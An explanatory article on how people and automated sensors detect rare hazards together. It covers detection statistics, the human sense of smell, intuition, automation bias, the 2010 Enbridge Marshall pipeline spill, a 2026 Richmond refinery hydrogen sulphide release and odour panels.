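# People and automated sensors in detection: combining human smell and intuition with machines

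## How people and sensors detect things, separately and together

In human–machine detection, a person and an automated sensor search together for something rare or hidden. Pipeline companies monitor for leaks with pressure instruments, while people who live along the pipe can smell them. Deminers sweep the ground with a handheld detector and listen to its tone. Radiologists read mammograms with an AI program that marks suspicious areas. The machine measures things that people sense badly or not at all, and it can work for hours without a break. The person contributes a sense of smell or a practised eye or ear, and often a judgement that they cannot fully explain.

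Combining people and sensors does not automatically improve a search. Both may miss the same targets, and a person who has a machine may stop looking. A few concepts describe most of what goes right and wrong, although each field has its own names for them.

### Hits, false alarms and rare targets

Take an inspection line that handles 10,000 items, 10 of which are targets: mines, tumours, weapons, whatever the search is for. The *base rate* is how common real targets are among everything inspected, here 0.1%. A sensor checks every item. Its *hit rate* is the share of the real targets that it flags; medical papers call this sensitivity. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of the harmless items that it flags. (Medical papers usually print the complement, specificity, so a 5% false-alarm rate appears there as 95% specificity.)

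Give the sensor a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which sounds respectable. It flags 9 of the 10 targets. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990 items, or about 500. Somebody now has to deal with roughly 509 alarms, of which 9 are real. The share of alarms that are real is the *positive predictive value*, and here it is a little under 2%. With hit rate $h$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

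$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

When targets are rare, $b$ is tiny and $f(1-b)$ is much larger than $hb$, so even a small false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. In a trial where half of the 10,000 items are targets, the same sensor would give 4,500 real alarms and 250 false ones, a positive predictive value of 95%. That figure would be accurate for the trial, but a buyer could learn very little from it about what to expect in the field.

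Both rates also depend on the *threshold*, which is how much evidence a detector requires before it reports a target. If raising the sensor's threshold cuts the hit rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, the line gets 7 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed target does and how much effort it takes to check an alarm. People have thresholds too. A nervous inspector flags more items than a relaxed one without being any better at telling targets from other items. A hit rate is therefore informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, since flagging every item gives a hit rate of 100%.

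### Adding a second detector

Suppose a person joins the sensor on the line and also flags 90% of targets and 5% of harmless items. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the person is no more or less likely to be wrong about an item when the sensor is wrong about it. We can then multiply their rates. The chance that both flag a target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both flag a harmless item is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If one flag is enough, the pair misses a target only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and it flags 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of harmless items.

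| Rule for raising an alarm | Targets flagged, of 10 | Harmless items flagged, of 9,990 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor alone | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| Both must flag the item | about 8 | about 25 | 24% |
| Either flag suffices | about 10 | about 974 | 1.0% |
| Person always follows the sensor | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The same two detectors can make a strict system or a sensitive one, depending on how their flags are combined. Requiring both to agree removes 95% of the false alarms but adds, on average, slightly less than one missed target. Accepting a flag from either one catches nearly every target but almost doubles the number of false alarms.

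The bottom row of the table is the same as the sensor alone. A person who always follows the sensor adds nothing, however good their own eyes are, and the rule for combining the verdicts makes no difference because there is only one verdict. Partial copying also removes most of the second check's value. If the person copies the sensor on a random half of the items and judges the rest independently, and both must flag an item, false alarms rise from 25 to about 262. A supervisor looking at the records would see only that the two detectors usually agree.

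In practice, detectors' errors are not fully independent, because a target that is faint for one detector tends to be faint for the others. This overlap makes the gains smaller than those in the table. It is most likely to stay small when the detectors use very different evidence, as a human nose and a pressure gauge or camera do.

### What the nose does well and badly

Biology sets much of the threshold for smell. The odour threshold of a substance is the concentration below which an average person cannot tell it from clean air. Yoshio Nagata, at the Japan Environmental Sanitation Center, spent twelve years measuring these thresholds. His *Measurement of Odor Threshold by Triangle Odor Bag Method* covers 223 substances, whose thresholds span a factor of about two billion, from 0.77 parts per trillion for isoamyl mercaptan, a sulphur compound, to 1,500 parts per million for propane. Williams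 and Ringsdorf (2020) describe the procedure in *Human odour thresholds are tuned to atmospheric chemical lifetimes*. A panellist sniffs three bags, one of which contains the odorant. Each time the panellist picks the right bag, the experimenter dilutes the sample further, until the panellist can no longer find it. When Nagata repeated 25 of the measurements, the highest and lowest results for a substance differed by a factor of 1.2 to 5.2, which is small compared with the range across substances.

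As a group, sulphur compounds have the lowest odour thresholds, and simple hydrocarbons such as propane have the highest. The human nose can therefore be excellent at detecting one gas and useless for another.

Comparisons between human and animal smell give mixed results. In *Olfactory Sensitivity for Six Predator Odorants in CD-1 Mice*, mice were more sensitive than people to four of the odorants and less sensitive to the other two. *Olfactory sensitivity for mold-associated odorants in CD-1 mice and spider monkeys* compares mice with published human figures for eight mould smells. For six of them, the lowest average threshold for a human group was below that of the best mouse. But in *The effect of odor enrichment on olfactory acuity*, mice were more than fifteen orders of magnitude more sensitive than people to limonene, a citrus smell, and the paper uses this result to argue against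 the idea that human and rodent noses are comparable. Differences in method probably account for some of that gap, and the same paper acknowledges that comparisons between species are problematic. The safe conclusion is that people smell some substances extremely well.

People do not notice most of what they could smell. *Why human olfaction should not be modeled on theories and tasks of vision* gives the example of walking from bedroom to kitchen to bathroom in the morning. The rooms smell different, and anyone who sniffs deliberately can tell, but people normally notice a smell only when it is unexpected in its setting. *Is Novelty Detection Important in Long-Term Odor Memory?* presents the theory that people associate an odour with the situation in which it occurs, so they notice a deviation but not the usual smell. If that is right, the nose works as a change detector, and people do not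 need to be told what to look for. The theory may be too simple. Participants in the study *Odours count* clicked a finger counter whenever they noticed a smell, and their daily totals ranged from 0 to 362. It is hard to believe that 362 smells in one day were all unexpected, though the counter itself probably made people pay more attention.

Adaptation is the drawback of a sense of smell that responds to change. According to *A “Misfit” Theory of Spontaneous Conscious Odor Perception (MITSCOP)*, people lose all sensitivity to a steady smell within a few minutes and recover it slowly, while their sensitivity to other smells stays largely intact. Someone who walks into a room with a slow leak may therefore smell it at once when the people already there cannot.

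Hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas that smells of rotten eggs, is the worst case for detection by smell, because people lose the ability to smell it as the danger rises. *Hydrogen Sulfide*, a guidance page from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, puts the odour threshold between 0.01 and 1.5 parts per million (ppm). At 100 ppm, people stop smelling the gas within 2 to 15 minutes and become drowsy after 15 to 30. They may take the fading smell to mean that the leak is fading. OSHA therefore tells workers not to rely on smell to judge whether the gas is still present or has reached harmful levels. The lower end of OSHA's threshold range is also uncertain. Under the Danish EPA's *Industrial odour control*, members of odour panels are expected to detect hydrogen sulphide at about 0.0006 ppm, roughly one-seventeenth of OSHA's lowest figure. Differences in who is smelling the gas and under what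 conditions presumably explain much of the gap.

People can smell some other gases only at concentrations above the legal exposure limit. NOAA's *Chemical Hazards and Reactions*, training material from the US ocean and weather agency, lists odour thresholds next to these limits. People smell hydrazine only at 3.7 ppm, although the limit is 1 ppm, and methyl formate only at 2,000 ppm, although the limit is 100 ppm. By contrast, they smell ammonia at 5 ppm, well under its limit of 50 ppm.

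People are also poor at identifying and locating the source of a smell. In daily life the air carries a mixture of odors from many objects, which people perceive as one smell and usually cannot separate, so naming the source is difficult. Williams and Ringsdorf explain that a molecule that survives long in the air can carry a smell a long way, but its concentration then changes so little from place to place that following it to the source at close range is hard. Molecules that break down quickly have steeper concentration gradients but do not travel as far. People can learn to track a scent trail with training, but an untrained person typically reports only that something smells wrong nearby, and an instrument has to identify and locate the source.

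### When to trust an intuition

An experienced nurse or inspector may also sense that something is wrong when no smell is involved. An *intuition* is a fast judgement, usually learned from experience, that the person cannot fully explain. Psychologists long disagreed about its worth. Daniel Kahneman had shown that confident intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in burning buildings without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

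The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon defined intuition as simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, which provides the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with a developing infection before the blood tests turned positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular cases with the nurses in detail. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

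If intuition is recognition, it deserves trust only when two conditions hold. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relations between what a person can observe and what is actually the case. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein think that firefighting and much of medicine are regular enough to meet the first condition, and that picking individual stocks is not. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue but did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

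A person's confidence in a hunch is a poor guide to its accuracy. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence depends on how consistent the evidence is, even when there is little of it, and that people cannot tell whether their own hunches come from skill or from a mental shortcut. A professional may also be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. An outsider can instead check the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

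People who search for rare targets often get poor feedback. An inspector who stops a harmless item learns of the mistake within minutes, but may never hear about a real target they let through. In the example above, a person who checks 10,000 items sees ten targets and misses one, and they usually learn nothing from that miss. Experience alone is therefore weak evidence of skill in such a job, unless someone plants test targets or traces the misses afterwards.

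Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. They think algorithms do better at two extremes, when cues are so weak that only perfect consistency can exploit them and when the environment is so predictable that people's occasional lapses of attention decide the outcome. They also insist that people keep supervising the algorithms, but note that supervisors tend to become passive.

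### Automation bias

That passivity is called *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It can cause an *omission error*, in which a person misses a target because the machine raised no alarm, or a *commission error*, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-type pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced both errors to the habit of relying on automated cues instead of looking for oneself.

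To call this a bias, one must show that people would have done better without the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made that comparison with a simulated flight task and 80 student volunteers. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details for an experiment of the same design with matching results. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. The eight trials included a total of 100 map and gauge events. Half of the students also had an automated aid on the screen that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong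 prompt on another six, when the instruments on the same screen contradicted it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with an automated aid missed about 41% of events when the aid gave no prompt, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it about 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong prompts. There is no comparison figure for these errors because the unaided group had no prompts to follow.

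Too much trust in the aid does not seem to explain this. The aid was 94% reliable at announcing events, but the students who used it guessed about 81% and still relied on it. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors.

Skitka reports that students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The paper's abstract puts the unaided group ahead, which is true for the events on which the aid failed. Compared with the unaided group, aided students got about 11 more events right where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it was silent or wrong. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. If students' behaviour stayed the same, it would stop improving the average score once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation counts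 every event as equally important, which would be unacceptable for a cockpit, where missing one fire matters more than missing a great many map markers.

Professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, make the same errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a false warning of an engine fire appeared and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. They had five other indicators available, and they wrote afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an earlier simulation in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist.

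Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when someone follows the machine without checking available contrary evidence, and strong when someone follows it despite knowing of that evidence. This distinction matters for any remedy, because making a gauge easier to see helps only people who did not look at it. The student experiment recorded button presses, so it cannot show how often each form occurred.

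### Ignoring the machine

People also err in the opposite direction through *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this unwarranted rejection as the counterpart of automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance. Military air defence offers examples of both. In the 2003 Iraq War, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system followed its wrong threat classifications and shot down a British and an American aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system, using a case in which a bias against the automation caused the harm.

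The *cry-wolf effect* is the narrower habit of ignoring or explaining away alarms after many false ones, and it can occur without a general distrust of machines. The sensor in the example produces about 56 alarms for every real one. An operator who dismissed them all would be right 98% of the time but would miss all nine targets the sensor found among the 10,000 items.

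## The Marshall oil spill: residents smelled the leak while the control room dismissed its alarms

On 25 July 2010, the crude-oil pipeline Line 6B burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Within seconds, alarms appeared in the control room of its owner, Enbridge, in Edmonton, Alberta. Within three hours, people around Marshall were reporting a strong smell. Yet Enbridge's staff did not learn of the leak until 11:17 the next morning, more than 17 hours after the rupture, when a gas utility worker phoned to report oil getting into a creek.

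About 843,444 gallons of crude oil escaped. Enbridge pumped 81% of it into the broken pipe on the second morning, when it tried twice to restart the line, hours after the first residents had called. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and two years later the clean-up had cost more than $767 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). The leak-detection software's alarms and the residents' calls both correctly indicated a leak, but the people who had to act on them believed neither.

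### Why a leak could pass for a bubble

Enbridge's leak-detection software, the Material Balance System (MBS), compared the oil entering a stretch of pipe with the oil leaving it. In its simplest form the sum is

$$\text{imbalance} = V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}} - \Delta V_{\text{pipe}}$$

where the last term is the change in the amount of oil inside the pipe. When a full pipeline runs steadily, that term is close to zero, so oil that goes in and does not come out has leaked. The real system was more elaborate. It ran a hydraulic model of the pipeline, fed it live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density, and compared the flow that the model predicted with the flow that the meters measured. Its alarms came in three grades: a 5-minute alarm indicated the largest leak rate, a 20-minute alarm a smaller one and a 2-hour alarm the smallest.

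The sum becomes unreliable when a bubble forms in the pipe. This happens when the pressure at some point drops low enough for the oil to turn to vapour, and engineers call it *column separation*. Oil pumped in afterwards fills the bubble instead of coming out at the far end, so the meters show the same readings as they would in a leak, and the software cannot calculate how much oil the pipe holds. Enbridge's flowchart for the MBS described the software as unreliable in this state. Column separation was also routine. One analyst who interpreted MBS alarms told investigators that it accounted for three of the five calls he got on a typical shift.

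But a rupture can also create a bubble, because oil runs out and leaves a void in the pipe, which the software indicates as column separation. The bubble therefore did not rule out a leak.

The control room also had evidence that a harmless bubble was unlikely at Marshall. Bubbles commonly form where a pipeline crosses high ground, and the land between Marshall and the next pump station is fairly flat, rising at most 100 feet. On Line 6B, the control centre had attributed only three earlier alarms to column separation, none of them near Marshall. The belief that such alarms usually meant a bubble came from experience across Enbridge's whole network and was a poor guide to this stretch of pipe. The NTSB found that the operators did not check the elevation profile or the alarm history before accepting the analysts' explanation.

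### The first evening

At 5:58 p.m. an operator in Edmonton was finishing the first step of a planned ten-hour shutdown, switching off the pumps one station at a time, when the pipe tore open along nearly seven feet. His screen showed two pressure alarms and a notice that the Marshall pump station had shut itself down, all at nearly the same time. By 6:03 he also had a 5-minute alarm from the material balance system (MBS). At 6:05 the analyst on duty told him that column separation near Marshall had caused the MBS alarm.

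The MBS alarm then cleared, and the operators stopped worrying. It would have cleared even with a leak, because the system compares flows and the shutdown had stopped the flow. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night. Enbridge's written procedure listed several "leak triggers", including sudden pressure drops, a station shutting itself down as the pressure dropped, and an active MBS alarm. If any three occurred, the operator had to stop the line and the shift lead had to alert field staff. The line was already stopping, but nobody called the field staff in Michigan.

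A new crew took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. Its shift lead and Line 6B operator later said their predecessors had not mentioned the alarms. Enbridge did not require a written handover.

Meanwhile, in Marshall, a gas utility sent out a technician at 8:56 p.m. because a household had reported smelling natural gas. At 9:25 a resident called 911 about "a very, very, very strong odor, either natural gas or maybe crude oil". The report was a good one because the caller had driven the road in both directions, knew the wind was from the north, and could say that the smell stopped at some tanks opposite the airport. The dispatcher told the fire department about a bad smell of natural gas near the airport but didn't mention crude oil.

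Firefighters searched industrial buildings and several pipeline facilities with a combustible-gas indicator, which measures vapour as a percentage of the lowest concentration that can explode, but detected nothing. For the oil in Line 6B, that concentration is 0.8% of the air, or 8,000 parts per million, so a reading of just 1% would require about 80 parts per million. People can smell many substances at a tiny fraction of that. The NTSB thought the meter would probably not have detected the oil unless it was very close to the source. The gas technician correctly found no gas leak, and the firefighters left at 10:54 p.m.

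At 11:33 an employee at a local business called 911 about a smell of natural gas. The dispatcher said the fire department had already been out, and sent nobody. In the 14 hours after the first emergency call, 911 received seven more calls about strong gas or petroleum smells in the same area. The dispatchers repeatedly gave the same answer and never sent the firefighters back.

### Two restarts

At 4:04 a.m. Enbridge's night operator began pumping again. The first MBS alarm came eight minutes later, and the night analyst, who had spent 20 years as a pipeline operator, also blamed column separation. He noticed that nobody had adjusted the software for a pump station that Enbridge had closed during an inspection. The missing adjustment may have produced extra signs of column separation, and it made the alarms even less credible.

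Enbridge required staff to stop the line if they could not explain or correct an abnormal reading within ten minutes. The company had adopted this rule after a 1991 spill at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in which its control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into a ruptured pipe for more than an hour. On Line 6B, the shift lead instead used an unapproved draft procedure, which started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe. He estimated that refilling would take 20 minutes, but the pumps ran for an hour.

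During that hour the operator told a colleague at Sarnia, the terminal at the far end of the line, that either the pipe had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." Oil was entering the pipe at about 396,000 gallons an hour, and Sarnia had received 71,062 gallons since the start. One of Enbridge's procedures treated a gap of more than 10% between the volumes pumped in and received as a confirmed leak.

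The crew stopped the pumps at 5:03 a.m. and called the on-call supervisor at 6:35. He thought they could either call it a leak or call it column separation and try again. The shift lead asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid. The analyst said it was "false" because the software was unreliable when there was a bubble. The supervisor told them to try again. The Sarnia operator later told investigators he had raised the possibility of a leak with the analyst and both shift leads that morning, and that the analyst had dismissed it.

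The second start lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 a.m., and the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. Just before he went home, the night operator told Sarnia that it looked like a leak to him, and added, "Something about this feels wrong." He was right, and Kahneman and Klein's theory of intuition suggests why. Few people in the control room had ever seen a rupture, so he had probably never had the chance to learn what one looks like. But he had presumably started pipelines many times and got quick feedback each time. His sense that this start was abnormal therefore deserved more trust than anyone's opinion about the cause, including his own.

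The morning crew's operator reviewed the recorded data, saw the previous evening's pressure collapse at Marshall and told his shift lead at once. At 10:16 the crew's other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager was not convinced. He said nobody had phoned, and "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that, you know and smell it." People in Marshall had been phoning about the smell for 13 hours, but they had called 911 and the gas companies. The manager was content for the control room to start the line a third time.

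The call came an hour later from an employee of Consumers Energy, a gas and electricity company that had received roughly 20 calls about gas leaks. Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the break within about a minute.

### The control room's error

The MBS software correctly raised its most serious alarm within five minutes of the rupture and again during each restart. The staff discounted the alarms partly because of the cry-wolf effect, since most MBS alarms they had seen came from bubbles or instrument faults.

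Describing the alarm as "false" rather than unreliable made this worse. Under their flowchart, analysts were supposed to report that the software was showing column separation and was not reliable, then leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. The flowchart did not use the words "valid" or "false", but these were control-room terms, and operators and shift leads expected to hear one or the other. If the crew had heard that the alarm was unreliable, they would have had to look at other evidence to decide whether there was a leak. They heard "false" and took the question as settled. NTSB concluded that they gave more weight to the analyst's mistaken interpretation than to dependable signs of a leak, such as zero pressure.

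Having several people consider the alarms that morning should have been a safeguard, but the operator, the shift lead and the supervisor all accepted the analyst's explanation without looking for another. They provided no second check, like the person on the inspection line who always follows the sensor. NTSB describes the analyst as the team's leader in practice, though he was outside the chain of command. He had gone beyond his job by proposing both a cause and a remedy, and the supervisor had in effect swapped roles with him. NTSB had seen this pattern in a 1990 case at Detroit, when an airline captain who had just returned from a long absence let his first officer navigate on the ground in poor visibility. The first officer directed the aircraft onto a runway where another was taking off.

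Enbridge's training had done little to prevent these errors. The company taught its operators individually, with instructors playing the parts of their colleagues, and never trained operators, analysts, shift leads and supervisors together. Operators practised recognising leaks on a simulator once a year, but the simulator had no MBS alarms, so they never practised the judgement they got wrong. Operators had to requalify every three years, but the other staff did not, including the analysts and supervisors who overrode the operators' doubts.

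### The responders' error, and what a silent detector proves

The firefighters trusted a machine too much. They smelled something strong, but when their meter detected nothing, they concluded that there was no leak. This was an omission error. They were looking for natural gas with a meter suited to finding it at close range, and once they had ruled out gas, they did not consider what else might be causing the smell.

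How much a blank reading should count depends on how likely the meter was to react to a leak if there was one. Let $b$ be the probability of a leak before anyone uses the meter, $h$ the meter's hit rate from where the searcher is standing, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Then

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{no reading}) = \frac{b(1-h)}{b(1-h) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the firefighters think a leak is as likely as not, and the meter never gives a false alarm. If the meter would detect 95% of leaks from that distance, a blank reading cuts the probability of a leak from 50% to about 5%. If it would detect only 10%, the probability falls only to 47%, which is little reason to stop looking. These detection rates are invented, but judging by NTSB's remark about the meter, the firefighters were much closer to the second case. Each later call should then have raised the probability. NTSB attributes the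 dispatchers' response to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a decision already made and discount the rest.

The same formula applies to the regional manager in Chicago. He treated the public as a detector with a high hit rate, and many people did notice the smell and call. But few of their reports had any chance of reaching Enbridge, so the hit rate relevant to him, the chance that a leak would lead to a call to Enbridge, was low. No one in the control room phoned Marshall to ask, either.

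Residents called the wrong organisations because few of them knew much about the pipeline. In a 2009 survey, 23% of the affected public and 47% of emergency officials described themselves as very well informed about pipelines in their community. Enbridge's yearly brochures did not show where its pipe ran, but referred readers to markers on the ground and a national mapping system. Five months before the rupture, one person from Marshall's city fire department and two from the township's attended a training session that Enbridge held for local emergency services. On the night of the spill, the firefighters neither searched along the pipeline nor called Enbridge. The NTSB concluded that if they had found the break and called, the two restarts might never have happened.

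### What changed afterwards

Enbridge doubled the number of simulated emergencies for operators to two a year, put technical specialists in the control room and introduced written shift handovers. It barred staff and supervisors from overriding approved procedures, restated the ten-minute rule and installed more flow meters on Line 6B. Analysts may now say only whether an alarm is valid, which stops them from directing the response. But they still have only two options, a limit that had led to "unreliable" being reported as "false".

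The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million for 24 violations. The NTSB asked PHMSA to require team training like that of airline crews, who practise challenging and supporting one another. It also asked Enbridge to train its control-room staff as a team twice a year, including on the MBS software.

Less changed in how smell reports are handled. Enbridge revised its public awareness plan in 2011 and set up a committee to measure the plan's results. The NTSB asked the national associations of fire chiefs and emergency call centres to tell their members about the Marshall spill and urge them to find out what pipelines run through their areas. None of the NTSB's 19 new recommendations would require a call centre to contact nearby pipeline operators when complaints about a smell accumulate.

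### Counting who notices first

Marshall is a single accident, so it cannot show how often people notice a leak before the instruments do. A US law of January 2012 required PHMSA to study the technical limits of leak detection. That December, Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) gave the agency their *Leak Detection Study*, which reviewed pipeline releases from January 2010 to July 2012, a period that includes Marshall. They charted who or what first identified the releases, separately for main liquid pipelines, the gathering lines that collect oil from wells, and gas transmission lines. They also examined larger-than-average spills on their own, because a slow seep and a rupture pose different problems for software that measures flow.

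Percentages of this kind are easy to dispute because they depend on which releases are counted. If there were 100 releases, 50 of them on pipelines with working leak-detection software, and the software was the first to find 10, it was first to find 10% of all releases but 20% of those on lines where it was running. If 20 of those 50 leaks were too small for it to detect, it was first to find a third of the rest. The software's maker might reasonably quote the last figure. The first is more informative for someone living beside a pipeline, because it includes lines with no software and leaks the software cannot detect.

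The results also depend on whether spills are weighted by number or by volume. Marshall counts as one release, but it spilled more than 84 releases of 10,000 gallons each combined. Records of who "first identified" a leak also need careful reading. For Marshall, such a record would name the gas utility worker, although the software had raised an alarm more than 17 hours earlier. These data measure the combined performance of the instruments and the people who interpret them, so a low score for the software may partly reflect alarms that somebody explained away.

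### Richmond, 2026: a refinery that did not recognise its own smell

On the evening of 22 October 2026, people in Richmond and San Pablo, California, smelled rotten eggs. Richmond's mayor said that night that the oil company Chevron, which has a refinery in the city, and the gas utility PG&E were both investigating. Umanzor (2026) reported in *Egg-like stench in Richmond area traced to hydrogen sulfide from Chevron refinery* that officials at first suspected a gas leak, as people in Marshall had. Chevron said it was aware of an odour and was reviewing its operations.

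It was hydrogen sulphide from the refinery. Hemmila's *Rotten egg smell* reports that a monitor belonging to the Bay Area Air District, the regional air regulator, had recorded an hourly average above 200 parts per billion at 8 p.m. The state's health guideline for an hour's exposure is 30 parts per billion. People can easily smell the gas at these levels, which are far too low to knock out their sense of smell. Residents and an instrument suited to measuring the gas therefore both detected it from the start.

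In a Q&A that Hemmila quotes, the county fire district, which runs the local hazardous-materials programme, said that residents should have received a public health advisory that night, but that Chevron "failed to recognize that there was an incident on site" and that the smell was coming from its site. By the time the company realised, the measured levels had dropped below the threshold for action, and it sent only the lowest grade of alert, shortly after midnight. The district has since raised the incident to Level 2, which requires Chevron to investigate the root cause.

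Finding the source took much longer. Air District and Chevron staff smelled the gas as they walked through the refinery at about 10:21 the next morning. At 3:26 p.m. Chevron told the regulator that it had traced the emissions to a section of the flare system that was out of service for maintenance. The company stopped them at 4:56 p.m. It estimates that 33,900 pounds of hydrogen sulphide escaped over 42 hours, or about 800 pounds an hour. The law requires a report for 100 pounds in a day. If the release was continuous until 4:56, it began around 11 p.m. on 21 October, about 21 hours before the monitor's peak.

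The public's sense of smell was a poor guide to whether gas was still escaping. Umanzor reported that the smell was gone by Friday morning, 23 October, but the gas kept escaping until late that afternoon. Chevron believes that the height of the flare stack and the changing winds dispersed the odour over a large area. A lack of complaints on Friday was no better evidence that the leak had stopped than the lack of phone calls had been in Edmonton.

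Contra Costa County, which includes Richmond, does have a formal rule that three or more smell complaints from outside a site within an hour call for a Level 1 alert, according to the local news service Richmond Confidential. The rule has worked, as in December 2023, when Chevron reported three confirmed complaints in an hour and accepted that its refinery was the source, in a notice quoted in Contra Costa News' *Air District Responds to Air Quality Complaints at Chevron Refinery* (2023). Its staff had found a fault in a bioreactor. But refineries choose the initial alert level themselves and the authorities review it afterwards, so the first warning depends on the company recognising that the smell is its own.

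The rule requires three complaints within an hour, so it can miss complaints that arrive more slowly. Bay Area Air District's *Incident Report* (2025) records that people in nearby Martinez complained of refinery smells at 10:45 a.m., 11:56 a.m. and 1:05 p.m. on 1 February 2025. Those three complaints spanned 140 minutes and would not have met the rule, though the Air District had begun its own response by 1:45 p.m. A looser rule would catch more slow leaks, but it would also send inspectors to more drains and bonfires. We can't tell from Marshall and Richmond where to set the threshold, because both are known cases in which something had leaked. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require a count of the smell complaints for which no leak was found.

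The number of complaints can also exaggerate the evidence. The Air District received 226 about the Richmond release, but the police and the mayor had posted public alerts, and some people probably went outside to check for a smell because they had read one. The first few independent calls are stronger evidence than a hundred later ones.

A fixed monitor provides a check that does not depend on what people have read, as long as it can measure the gas. In October 2023 the Air District rejected the fence-line monitoring programmes of all five refineries in its area, and KALW's *Chevron's Richmond oil refinery agrees to enhanced pollution monitoring* (2025) reports that Chevron was the first to agree to improvements, including better measurement of hydrogen sulphide. Russell (2025), in *Air District Fines Chevron Over Air Quality Monitoring Lapses*, describes a $900,000 fine that followed an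 audit of the Richmond refinery. The audit found 20 inadequate monitors, and the regulator said that parts of the system could not detect the full range of possible emissions. Chevron had fixed all 20 by the time Bay Area Air District (2025) announced the fine, so they do not explain what happened the following October. Before the repairs, however, anyone who checked a neighbour's complaint against one of those monitors could have made the same mistake as the Marshall firefighters.

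## Odour panels and electronic noses

A hydrogen sulphide monitor could confirm the complaints in Richmond because one gas was causing the smell. Composting plants, landfills and sewage works give off mixtures of many compounds, and a meter for a single gas cannot show how strongly the mixture smells. Laboratories therefore use an *odour panel*, a group of selected and trained people who sniff samples under a fixed protocol. A panel cannot stand at a plant's fence all year, so some operators also install an *electronic nose*, an array of gas sensors with software that classifies their combined response. The software is trained on samples that a panel has measured, so its training data include any errors the panel made.

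### Measuring a smell by diluting it

European laboratories follow a standard called EN 13725. Its method is *dynamic olfactometry*, in which a machine dilutes the sample with odourless air and people sniff the result. CEN's *Stationary source emissions* (2022), the current edition from the European standards body, defines the detection threshold as the dilution at which people have a 50% chance of noticing the smell. The odour concentration is the dilution factor needed to get there:

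$$\text{dilution factor} = \frac{V_{\text{sample}} + V_{\text{clean air}}}{V_{\text{sample}}}$$

If one litre of sample must be mixed with 99 litres of clean air to reach the detection threshold, the dilution factor is 100 and the sample contains 100 European odour units per cubic metre. By convention, one odour unit equals 123 micrograms of n-butanol, an alcohol, in a cubic metre of clean air, or 40 parts per billion.

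Laboratories also use n-butanol to choose panel members. Turek (2021), in *Recruiting, training and managing a sensory panel in odor nuisance testing*, gives the accepted range for a candidate's average threshold as 62 to 246 micrograms per cubic metre, which is half to twice the reference value. The range excludes people with unusually sharp or dull noses because the panel has to represent the general population. Candidates must also be consistent, and *Determination of Odor Intensity of Binary Gas Mixtures Using Perceptual Models* gives a factor of 2.3 as the limit for the standard deviation of a person's repeated results.

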